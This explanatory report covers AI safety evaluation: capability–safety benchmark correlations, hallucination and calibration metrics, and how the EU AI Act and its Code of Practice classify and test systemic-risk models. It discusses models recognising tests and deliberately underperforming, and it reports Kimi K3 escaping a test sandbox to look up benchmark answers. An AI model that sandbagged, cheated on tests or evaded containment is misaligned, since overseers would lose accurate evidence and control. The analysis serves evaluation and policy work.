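*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how widespread this overlap was among the safety benchmarks of the time. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. If larger models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can train a larger model and announce that it is safer without having done any work on safety.

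They gave each model a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks, using principal components analysis, as Hobbhahn and colleagues later did. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping the middle two gives a correlation of 80 percent.

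For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. These are some of their results for 26 chat models:

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
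| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a judging model prefers | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, facts supplied | Reading the facts correctly | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, facts missing | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −37.3% |
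| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without harm or power-seeking | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

GPQA is in this table because researchers used it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is also one of the four benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score. Using GPQA to study supervision is reasonable, but a higher score alone means only that a model knows more science.

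The two halves of BBQ, a test of social bias, differ by a small change in the question that affects what is being tested. For example, a question might describe a young and an old person in a shop and ask which of them was confused by the till. If the text doesn't say, a model that picks the old person is relying on a stereotype. When the text gives the answer, the model only has to read it. BBQ includes this second version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, had reported results from that version as safety results.

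ETHICS has a similar problem, since a model could answer its questions correctly and still behave badly. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of moral conduct may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

The paper describes the correlations of MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy with capability as low, which is misleading if it suggests that these benchmarks are independent of capability. The correlation for sycophancy is −66.8 percent, almost exactly as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks but in the opposite direction. The more capable models in the sample were more sycophantic. A developer couldn't improve this score by making a model larger, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing, but capability still predicts the result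 quite well. The three bias tests with correlations between −37.3 and 33.2 percent can more reasonably be called independent.

Even that claim is uncertain with so few models. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 33 percent would be compatible with a true value from about −6 to 64 percent. But they were not fully independent, because several came from the same developers and shared much of their training. The sample also dates from 2024, when Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B were near the top of the capability ranking. Training methods have changed a lot since then, so the individual percentages may not hold for current models.

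A high correlation also doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. A company with a large computing budget may also spend more on safety training, so both scores would rise, but for different reasons. And some improvements in safety do come from capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, whether or not its developer intended that. The objection to safetywashing is that developers credit such improvements to special safety work and assume that they also reduce the risk of misuse or deception.

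The PropensityBench results (Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with the study's findings on conduct, since they were only weakly related to general capability. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, which seems like an easy and useful precaution.

### Truthfulness and hallucination

A model may state something false because it doesn't know the answer, because it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, or because it knows the answer and says something else. Only the lack of knowledge is a matter of capability. A hallucination rate, the share of a model's answers or claims that are false, usually includes errors from all three causes.

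Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions:

- Model A knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 4 right. It gives 36 false answers.
- Model B also knows 60 answers but says "I don't know" to the rest. It gives no false answers.
- Model C knows 90 answers and guesses the other ten, getting 1 right. It gives 9 false answers.

C gives only a quarter as many false answers as A, but it has the same habit of guessing whenever it doesn't know, and both models' guesses are wrong 90 percent of the time. B knows no more than A but has a much better habit. To distinguish greater knowledge from a better habit, testers need to report how many questions the model knows and what share of the others it answers falsely. They can't observe a model's knowledge directly, but they could estimate it roughly by asking each question several times in different words.

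Constantin reports that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4 percent for Kimi K3 to 8.3 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These percentages don't show whether the new model knows more or has learned to make fewer claims it can't support.

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. It was meant to measure a model's tendency to repeat them, but its 81.2 percent correlation with capability suggests that knowledge largely determines the score. Ren and colleagues also tested models without chat training, which might simply repeat what people write online, and found a correlation of 69.7 percent.

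TruthfulQA fits poorly under harmful manipulation, where Vanschoren lists it. A skilled manipulator could get a perfect score, because deliberately misleading someone about a fact usually requires knowing it. To test for dishonesty, a tester first finds out what a model answers when it has no reason to say anything else. The tester then gives it a reason, such as a user who clearly wants to hear the opposite, and checks whether the answer changes.

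The choice of formula alone can turn a behavioural test into a capability test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

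Suppose a model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

Another model is always 100 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is better:

0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0 − 1)² = 0.10.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that depends on how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The calibration errors here are 0 and 0.01, so the second term accounts for almost all of the difference. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores on a language benchmark were 95.5 percent correlated with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score still works for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because its accuracy stays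 about the same.

### What popular question sets cover

Classification decisions like these can change how the whole field appears. In 2025, researchers had a language model label 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA. The model could give each question any number of labels, including none, from a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities taken from the Code of Practice.

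They concluded that the benchmarks concentrated on a few propensities. An average of 61.6 percent of the questions in the six benchmarks tested a tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2 percent tested unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in the collection concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three capabilities that matter for loss of control had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and carrying out AI research.

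The finding about propensities depends heavily on how the researchers classified MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and MMLU supplied more than four fifths of the questions with that label. But a model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually just doesn't know the answer. If those questions count as tests of knowledge instead, most of the collection measures general capability rather than propensity.

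The finding about missing capabilities doesn't depend on that choice, and it matters more for systemic risk. A provider could report excellent results on all six benchmarks and still have almost no evidence about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Using a language model to label the questions is a weakness, but it probably doesn't invalidate the result. Five experts checked the labelling by labelling a sample of 597 questions by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A sample that small would probably contain few or none of the questions on weapons or cyberattacks, so it can't show how well the model recognised them. But even if the model missed half of those questions, there would still be very few.

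The choice of benchmarks limits the finding more. All six are sets of questions, which are a poor way to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer or carry out a research project. Developers and government institutes test such abilities with agent tasks, which the researchers left out to focus on the benchmarks that companies report most often. The zeros therefore show only that ordinary question-based benchmarks don't cover loss of control.

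### Models that recognise tests

Every test in this section assumes that the model isn't changing its behaviour because it is being tested. A model that recognises tests could spoil a safety evaluation by behaving well in the test and badly elsewhere, or spoil a capability evaluation by deliberately doing worse than it can.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises 90 percent of the test scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, testers will see it misbehave in only 1 percent. Running more scenarios will only make the testers more confident in a figure that is ten times too low. Similarly, a model that could solve 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those it could solve will score 40 percent.

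Deliberate underperformance makes failure in a capability test weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. A real success, such as breaking into a server, is still good evidence of capability because the model can't fake it. Misbehaviour in a safety test is still a warning, although the model might have misbehaved because it noticed that the scenario was fictional and that nobody could be hurt. Good behaviour is much less informative if the model may have recognised the test.

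A model can recognise a test without having bad intentions. It may have seen many published tests during training and respond to their typical features, such as a folder of secrets that is unusually easy to find. Either way, the result won't carry over to situations that look different.

Deliberate underperformance requires both a capability and a propensity. The model must be able to recognize a test and work out what a convincing failure looks like, and it must also tend to use that ability. Evaluators can test the two separately. They can measure recognition by showing a model records of tests and of ordinary use and asking it to tell them apart. They can look for the tendency by giving the model the same tasks with different consequences attached, for example by telling it in one version that a high score will lead to restrictions. If its score drops only in that version, the model probably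 can do the tasks and is holding back.

A model can also score too high by cheating. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Its score on the questions it looked up would not measure whether it could solve them. But the escape is evidence that the model could get out of that sandbox and was willing to, which may matter more than the score when assessing the risk of loss of control.

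Vanschoren warns that providers, too, might deliberately lower a model's score on capability tests, since a high score can bring stricter legal duties. A company could do this without a deceptive model by using a weak prompt, allowing few attempts or leaving out useful tools, and the result would look like an ordinary failure. Outside testers can guard against this by repeating the test with their own setup, but a model that hides its abilities could fool them as well.

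Testers can make it harder for a model to hide an ability by fine-tuning it to do its best on similar tasks. They can also look for odd patterns, such as failing easy problems while solving hard ones. For safety tests, they can build scenarios from real conversations and compare the results with behaviour after release. None of these checks is conclusive, but a low score that holds up across several of them is much better evidence than one from a single test.

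## How the AI Act uses capability to decide which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act's duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risk apply only to the class of models designated as carrying systemic risk, and membership in that class depends largely on capability. A model's tendencies and safeguards matter a great deal once it is in the class, but they have little effect on whether it is included.

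### Two routes into the class

Under Articles 3(64) and 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The Act's preamble explains that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways for a model to be classified as carrying systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The second way is designation, where the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

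Before it designates a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which begin with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. The Commission's FAQ says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. So affordances can count as well as capability, but the criteria don't include how often a model misbehaves or how well its safeguards work.

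The AI Act's use of the word "impact" leaves it unclear whether a model can carry systemic risk because of its reach alone. A mediocre chatbot installed on 200 million phones would pose no systemic risk under Article 3(65), because nothing it does depends on frontier capabilities. Yet under Recital 111, a model should count if it has a significant impact on the EU market "due to its reach", and Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent impact. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

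### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The main advantage of compute is that a provider can estimate it before there is a model to run benchmarks on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should make this estimate before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

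A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just below the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the provider spends another 1 × 10^24 operations on generating private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on later training, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

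When a provider trains a model on synthetic data, the European Commission does not require it to count the compute used to train the model that generated the data. A fairly small model trained on the outputs of a much stronger one could therefore gain some of its abilities and stay well below the compute threshold.

On a literal reading of Article 51, a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations still carries systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the European Commission says it doesn't expect providers of models below that threshold to notify it or follow the systemic-risk rules unless it has designated their model. So below the threshold, high capability matters in practice only if the Commission learns of it and designates the model.

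The presumption can also catch too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, while the leading developers move on to much larger ones. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

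### Arguing that a model is not among the most advanced

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

The most direct argument against the presumption is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider should submit benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecast them from how performance grows with scale. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, training data, the tools it is expected to use and other features that affect its capabilities.

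These details are useful because a provider contesting the presumption has a reason to keep its model's scores low. If the architecture and data resemble those of much stronger models, the Commission has reason to ask whether the scores understate the model's capabilities. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

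The guidelines don't specify which score is low enough, only that the threshold will rise as the most advanced models improve. The single capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed could be used to set the threshold, but somebody would still have to choose the reference model. Without a published threshold, a provider near the frontier can't easily predict the Commission's decision.

A provider that contests its model's classification still has systemic-risk duties while the European Commission considers its arguments. If a model passes the threshold in March and the Commission accepts the provider's arguments in June, the duties apply from March to June. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. The Commission may consider evidence submitted after the notification, which helps a provider that could at first offer only forecasts.

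The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Further training that makes the model much more capable would presumably count as a substantial change. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII, in which case the provider would have to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

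### Whether safeguards count

The European Commission says that mitigations, whether in place or only planned, are "not suitable grounds" for leaving a model out of the systemic-risk class. This applies even when a provider admits that its model is among the most capable in the world but argues that strong refusals and filters make its use safe. When the Commission later addressed whether mitigations could keep a model out of the class, its answer began "Generally, no".

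The European Commission reasons that safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it. A provider can therefore use its filters as evidence that it has met its duties, but not as grounds for exemption from them. This seems right, because the duties include testing whether the filters work, and an exempt provider would not have to do that under the Act.

The European Commission accepts that a provider may claim that its model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons" than a lack of top capabilities, but says the claim must hold even without safety and security measures. A possible example is a video generator that took more than 10^25 operations to train and is as good as any other, but can't write code or answer questions about biology. Its provider would still need to address the risk of manipulation through fake videos.

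Removing dangerous material from the training data is a harder case. The Code lists data filtering among its safety mitigations, which suggests that a provider can't rely on it. But the European Commission also includes "data curation and processing techniques" in the information that may be relevant to a model's capabilities. If filtering made a model much weaker overall, the provider could presumably use the resulting scores. If filtering only left a frontier model with little knowledge of virology, the model would still have high-impact capabilities in general, and the provider would need one of the "other reasons". The guidelines don't say whether the Commission would accept that, and they are not legally binding.

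### What had changed by December 2026

The official text, consolidated on 27 July 2026 to include the AI Omnibus, still has the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission says on its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page that the threshold is "currently under review".

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for systemic risk under the AI Act to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note made the review a priority for the year but gave a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models looked set to pass it within months,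 according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list of models, but it would also remove any model that reached frontier capability with less compute. The Commission would then have to designate those models one at a time.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 and on providers' obligations don't mention any listed models, designation decisions or accepted arguments. There may still have been some, because Article 52 allows for the protection of trade secrets and doesn't require the Commission to publish its replies to providers.

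### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Capability also helps determine how much work a provider must do once its model is classified as carrying systemic risk. The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

Appendix 2 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, limits which models can serve as a reference. The reference must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The provider must know the reference well enough to compare it with the model being assessed. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider needs everything required for a full risk assessment, including the weights. OpenAI could therefore use its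 older model o3 as a reference, but a competitor with access only through the online service could not.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to that risk, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
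- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Only the second condition requires comparing test scores, and those scores measure capability. For propensities and safeguards, it is enough that the provider knows of no worrying difference. The main duty to run model evaluations still applies to a model with this status, and it includes evaluations of propensities. Without that duty, the condition would have a serious weakness, because a provider could remain unaware of a difference by not testing for it. The status mainly excuses the provider from arranging independent outside evaluations and from giving outside researchers free access after release.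 If the model has the status for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the updates to its Model Report that are otherwise due every six months.

Suppose a new model scores below the reference on general knowledge and virology but eight points higher on hacking. It may qualify for the status on biological risk, in which case the provider would not need an outside biology evaluation. It would probably not qualify on cyber offence, so the provider would still have to make the six-monthly updates, which are required if the model lacks the status for any risk.

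Losing outside evaluators matters most if the provider's own tests are poor. A model that deliberately underperforms could pass the light-weight benchmarks, and the outside evaluators, who are most likely to notice, would then not be testing it. The safety margin helps with ordinary errors, but it is hard to say how wide a margin would cover deliberate underperformance.

If the reference model loses its own status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped.

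### The exemption from security duties

Commitment 6 of the Code requires providers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. It doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable weights.

It makes sense to base the exemption from the security commitment on capability alone, because a model's safeguards offer little protection once a thief has the weights. If a more capable model is free to download, the thief gains very little from the theft. The exemption covers only the security commitment, so the provider must still have appropriate safeguards against misuse of the model it sells.

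The Code doesn't say how to compare the two models. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at mathematics, programming and hacking but much better at designing viruses. Its overall score would be lower, yet someone planning a biological attack would have good reason to steal it. The "similarly safe or safer" test avoids this problem by using separate scores for each risk. Commitment 6 should probably work the same way, with the exemption applying only if the open model is at least as good at everything relevant to the four specified risks.

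The exemption also covers more closed models as open models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on simulated networks suggest that open models are already highly capable at hacking, so many closed models that were worth stealing for that purpose a year ago may no longer be.

### Vanschoren's dual trigger

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes that a model's harmful tendencies should also count in deciding whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The study is based on the third draft of the Code, which had 16 safety and security commitments; the final version has ten. Like the other studies in its collection, it does not state the Commission's position.

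The proposal has two triggers, high general capability and harmful propensity shown in safety benchmarks, which are meant to work alongside a further criterion, the model's reach. Vanschoren says that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. Safety benchmarks would act as a "propensity filter" because they measure harmful behaviour directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from general ability.

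The study says that classification could rest on a "combination" of the two triggers, which leaves it unclear whether a model would have to meet both. The difference is large:

| Model | The Act now | Either trigger is enough | Both triggers are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability, good safety results | In | In | Out |
| Frontier capability, bad safety results | In | In | In |
| Weaker, bad safety results | Out unless designated | In | Out |
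| Weaker, good safety results | Out unless designated | Out | Out |

Requiring both would exempt a frontier model from the rules if it behaved well in tests, and the Commission rejects a similar argument about safeguards. It would also do nothing about dangerous weaker models, the main reason for the proposal. The "either" reading therefore fits Vanschoren's argument much better.

To keep costs down, Vanschoren suggests testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first take inexpensive tests of general capability and short tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in conversations with simulated users. A model that scored below a minimum level and showed no warning signs would usually need no further testing. The remaining models would take more demanding tests for specific dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, as would any model meant for a sensitive field such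 as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, even if its general capability was low.

Vanschoren justifies the tiers by arguing that an overly broad classification could burden small companies and discourage innovation, while an overly narrow one would leave serious dangers unaddressed. The study recommends that expert groups choose the thresholds and that the authorities update the safety benchmarks, probably every six months, as they would the capability benchmarks.

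The tiers don't quite match the argument for them. Vanschoren cites help with cyberattacks as one way a weaker model can be dangerous, but the first tier includes no hacking or weapons test. A model with modest general scores and unusual hacking skill could therefore pass it unnoticed, unless the model was meant for a sensitive field. Adding a short biology quiz and a few hacking tasks to the first tier would largely fix this.

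### Whether weaker models can pose systemic risk

The case for a second trigger starts from the fact that weaker models can do serious harm, partly because safeguards and access differ so much between models. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to use each of two models for an attack. The stronger model's safeguards stop all but one of them, who would have an 80 percent chance of success. The weaker model stops nobody, and each criminal would have a 40 percent chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.8 with the stronger model and 400 with the weaker one. Classifying models by capability alone would put only the stronger model under the systemic-risk rules.

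The legal objection is that harm of this kind may not count as systemic risk. Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Code treats that specificity as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. If dozens of older models could help with the same attacks, the risk is not specific to frontier models.

This objection describes the law correctly, but the law has an odd consequence. An attack that only the best models can support today may be within reach of ordinary models in two years. The risk would then no longer be specific to the frontier, even though more people could carry out the attack. In the Act's favour, defenders would have had two years to prepare, and placing duties on one more ordinary model would achieve little if criminals could download a similar one. This argument is stronger for software flaws, which companies can fix, than for biological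 weapons, where preparation may take much longer.

### Whether safety benchmarks would find the dangerous models

General capability scores overlook some dangerous models, because a model can be average overall but excellent at one thing. An evaluator could often find such a model by testing the specific capability. Vanschoren describes helping with nuclear attacks or cyberattacks as a dangerous propensity, but a model can't give useful help without the relevant knowledge or skill. Tests of virology or hacking would therefore catch many of the models that worry Vanschoren, even if no one measured what the models tend to do.

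Propensity tests would be most useful for assessing loss of control and manipulation, where two equally capable models may behave very differently. But Vanschoren acknowledges that evaluation in these two areas is still at an early stage. Several benchmarks the study lists for them, including METR's time horizon, measure capability, so they could not serve as a propensity trigger.

General safety benchmarks are more mature, but they would select the wrong models. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10 percent of the tests in AILuminate. If the Commission treated that failure rate as a warning sign, it could classify many small models as carrying systemic risk, some of them for bad answers about hate or self-harm that have little to do with the four specified risks. The Code's drafters wrote its systemic-risk duties with 5 to 15 providers in mind, and those duties would be a poor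 remedy for such answers.

### Whether a trigger based on behaviour would last

Users can remove a model's safeguards, and a provider can change its behaviour with a little more training, so safe behaviour is not a good reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk class. Unsafe behaviour could still be a reason to include one, because criminals don't need to remove safeguards from a model that already complies with their requests.

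A trigger based on bad behaviour would have a different weakness, because a provider could avoid the systemic-risk class by training its model until it passed the test. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with blackmail scenarios showed that such a model may still misbehave in other situations. The provider would then escape the duties, and the regulator would lose a useful test. A provider would find it much harder to remove a general capability without damaging its product.

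Timing is also a problem for a propensity test, because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins, when it can estimate compute but has no model to test. The model's behaviour will depend largely on the later stages of training, which may change several times before release. A propensity test could therefore add models to the class only late in development or after release, leaving their providers little time to prepare for the duties.

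Overall, the arguments support adding tests of dangerous capabilities to the classification, but not automatically classifying a model as carrying systemic risk because it behaves badly. If a model does poorly in a propensity test, it is better for the AI Office to examine it more closely, because an examination can take account of how the model is used and whether the provider has trained it on the test.

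### What would need a change in the law

The Commission could already do much of this. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes this necessary. It could therefore raise the compute threshold, or combine it with capability benchmarks that include hacking and biology. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold and, under Article 52, specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter also suggested creating a fast and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption, which would need no legislation.

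The Commission could not use these powers to classify a model as carrying systemic risk solely because it behaves badly, since the model would still need high-impact capabilities, or equivalent capabilities or impact. The powers also do not let the Commission change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A full version of the "either trigger" proposal would therefore require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

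It is less clear whether the Commission could add propensity to the criteria in Annex XIII. It could argue that a tendency to manipulate people, in a model with millions of users, is evidence of an equivalent impact. A provider could reply that a new kind of criterion goes beyond "specifying and updating" the existing ones, and that the risk is not specific to frontier capabilities. The Commission's argument would be strongest for a model already close to the frontier and weakest for the mediocre chatbot on 200 million phones.

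## What providers must evaluate under the AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models in the systemic-risk class four further duties, two of which concern testing. Point (a) requires them to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

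Article 55 doesn't distinguish capability evaluations from safety evaluations, but a provider would struggle to comply using only one kind, because systemic risk depends on the model's abilities as well as its tendencies and safeguards.

Providers may use the Code to show compliance until a European harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests to support a particular law. Article 55 grants the formal presumption of conformity only to providers that follow such a standard. CSET attributed a presumption to the Code's signatories, but Article 55 does not include one for them.

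### Capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects

The Code is more specific than the Act. Under Measure 3.2, providers are to evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The examples below come from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code.

| What to evaluate | Question | Examples from Appendix 1.3 | Kind of evaluation |
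|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What could the model do? | Hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight, recognising tests | Capability |
| Propensities | What would it do? | Resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models, ignoring the law | Safety |
| Affordances | What does its set-up let it do? | Access to tools, computing power, degree of human oversight | Part of both |
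| Effects | What happens when people use it? | No separate list, but related factors include the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders | Safety |

Affordances are conditions that can change the results of both kinds of evaluation, so they don't belong to either. More computing time may let a model solve harder hacking tasks, and a harmful tendency can do more damage when there is less human oversight. The Code's list also includes interactions with other AI models, a category broad enough to cover teams of agents like those in Vaid's experiments.

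Safeguards are not one of the four things to evaluate, but the list of affordances and circumstances includes how easily an adversary can remove a model's guardrails, and a separate duty requires providers to test safeguards. A few other entries are debatable. For example, the Code treats unreliable performance as a propensity, although a model may be unreliable because the task is too hard for it.

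The "and/or" leaves providers some choice about what to test for each risk. A provider might reasonably concentrate on capabilities and safeguards when evaluating biological weapons risk, but leaving out propensities would be much harder to justify when evaluating loss of control, which the Code traces partly to a model's tendencies.

### Choosing the risks and scenarios

Suppose the developer from the hospital example has signed the Code and wants to sell its model in the EU. The model broke into nine of thirty simulated hospital networks (30%), which is above the developer's threshold of 20%.

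Much of the work starts before the model is finished. The developer needs a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the developer will assess risks, which risks it will accept and what safeguards it will use at each risk level. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It also runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as particular stages of training. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

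The full assessment begins with a list of risks. The list always includes the four specified risks, and the developer must decide whether any of the Code's broader concerns also give rise to a systemic risk. For instance, the developer might consider whether long conversations with its model could harm users' mental health, and include that risk only if it is specific to the most advanced models.

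For each risk on the list, the developer writes one or more scenarios. The Code's cyber risk concerns large-scale attacks, so a scenario might involve people with ordinary programming skills using the model to attack dozens of hospitals. A break-in at one small hospital would be too narrow.

The developer then gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as past attacks on hospitals and what rival models can do, to help it design the evaluations. The evaluations must include some open-ended testing as well as tests for known dangers, because a fixed test of hospital networks might miss an ability that nobody expected.

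### What makes a test good enough

Appendix 3 of the Code requires the evaluations in a full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which testers ran it. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping the test questions out of the training data help. Thirty networks are a small sample. If they are representative of such networks, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 17 to 48 percent, so the result doesn't firmly establish that the model is above the developer's 20 percent threshold.

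A result has external validity if it is a good guide to what the model will do outside the test. The developer can support this by documenting how its simulations differ from real hospitals, for example that nobody in the simulations is watching for intruders. A test is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The developer can show this by, for example, giving the AI Office enough of the test materials to check.

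Testers must elicit the model's performance at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario would, and under conditions that match how people are expected to use the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly.

The Code's definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities. This is a little odd, because it isn't clear what it means to fully elicit a tendency to lie when testers can always invent a more tempting situation. Matching attackers' ability to elicit behavior is most useful for capability tests, and matching the expected conditions of use for propensity tests.

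Safeguard tests must include attacks, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning that removes refusals. The provider has to consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them and whether they are likely to become less effective. The more the provider's case for release relies on safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. If the hospital developer argues that its model is too weak to help attackers, most of its evidence should be about capability, but if it admits the model could help them and relies on filters to stop them, it needs strong evidence that the filters withstand attack.

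The Code says that giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators need relevant expertise, which they can show with a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method they designed, or three years of work in the field. They may also need access to the model's internal activity and its written reasoning.

### Estimating the risk

The Code requires the provider to model how each risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm, because test scores alone don't measure how much harm a model is likely to cause. The estimate can be numerical or use words such as "moderate" and "critical".

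In the hospital scenario, suppose the developer expects 200 people a year to try to misuse the model. It estimates that the model without safeguards would raise each person's chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points, which means 20 additional attacks a year. If the safeguards stop 95 percent of those attacks, one remains:

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.

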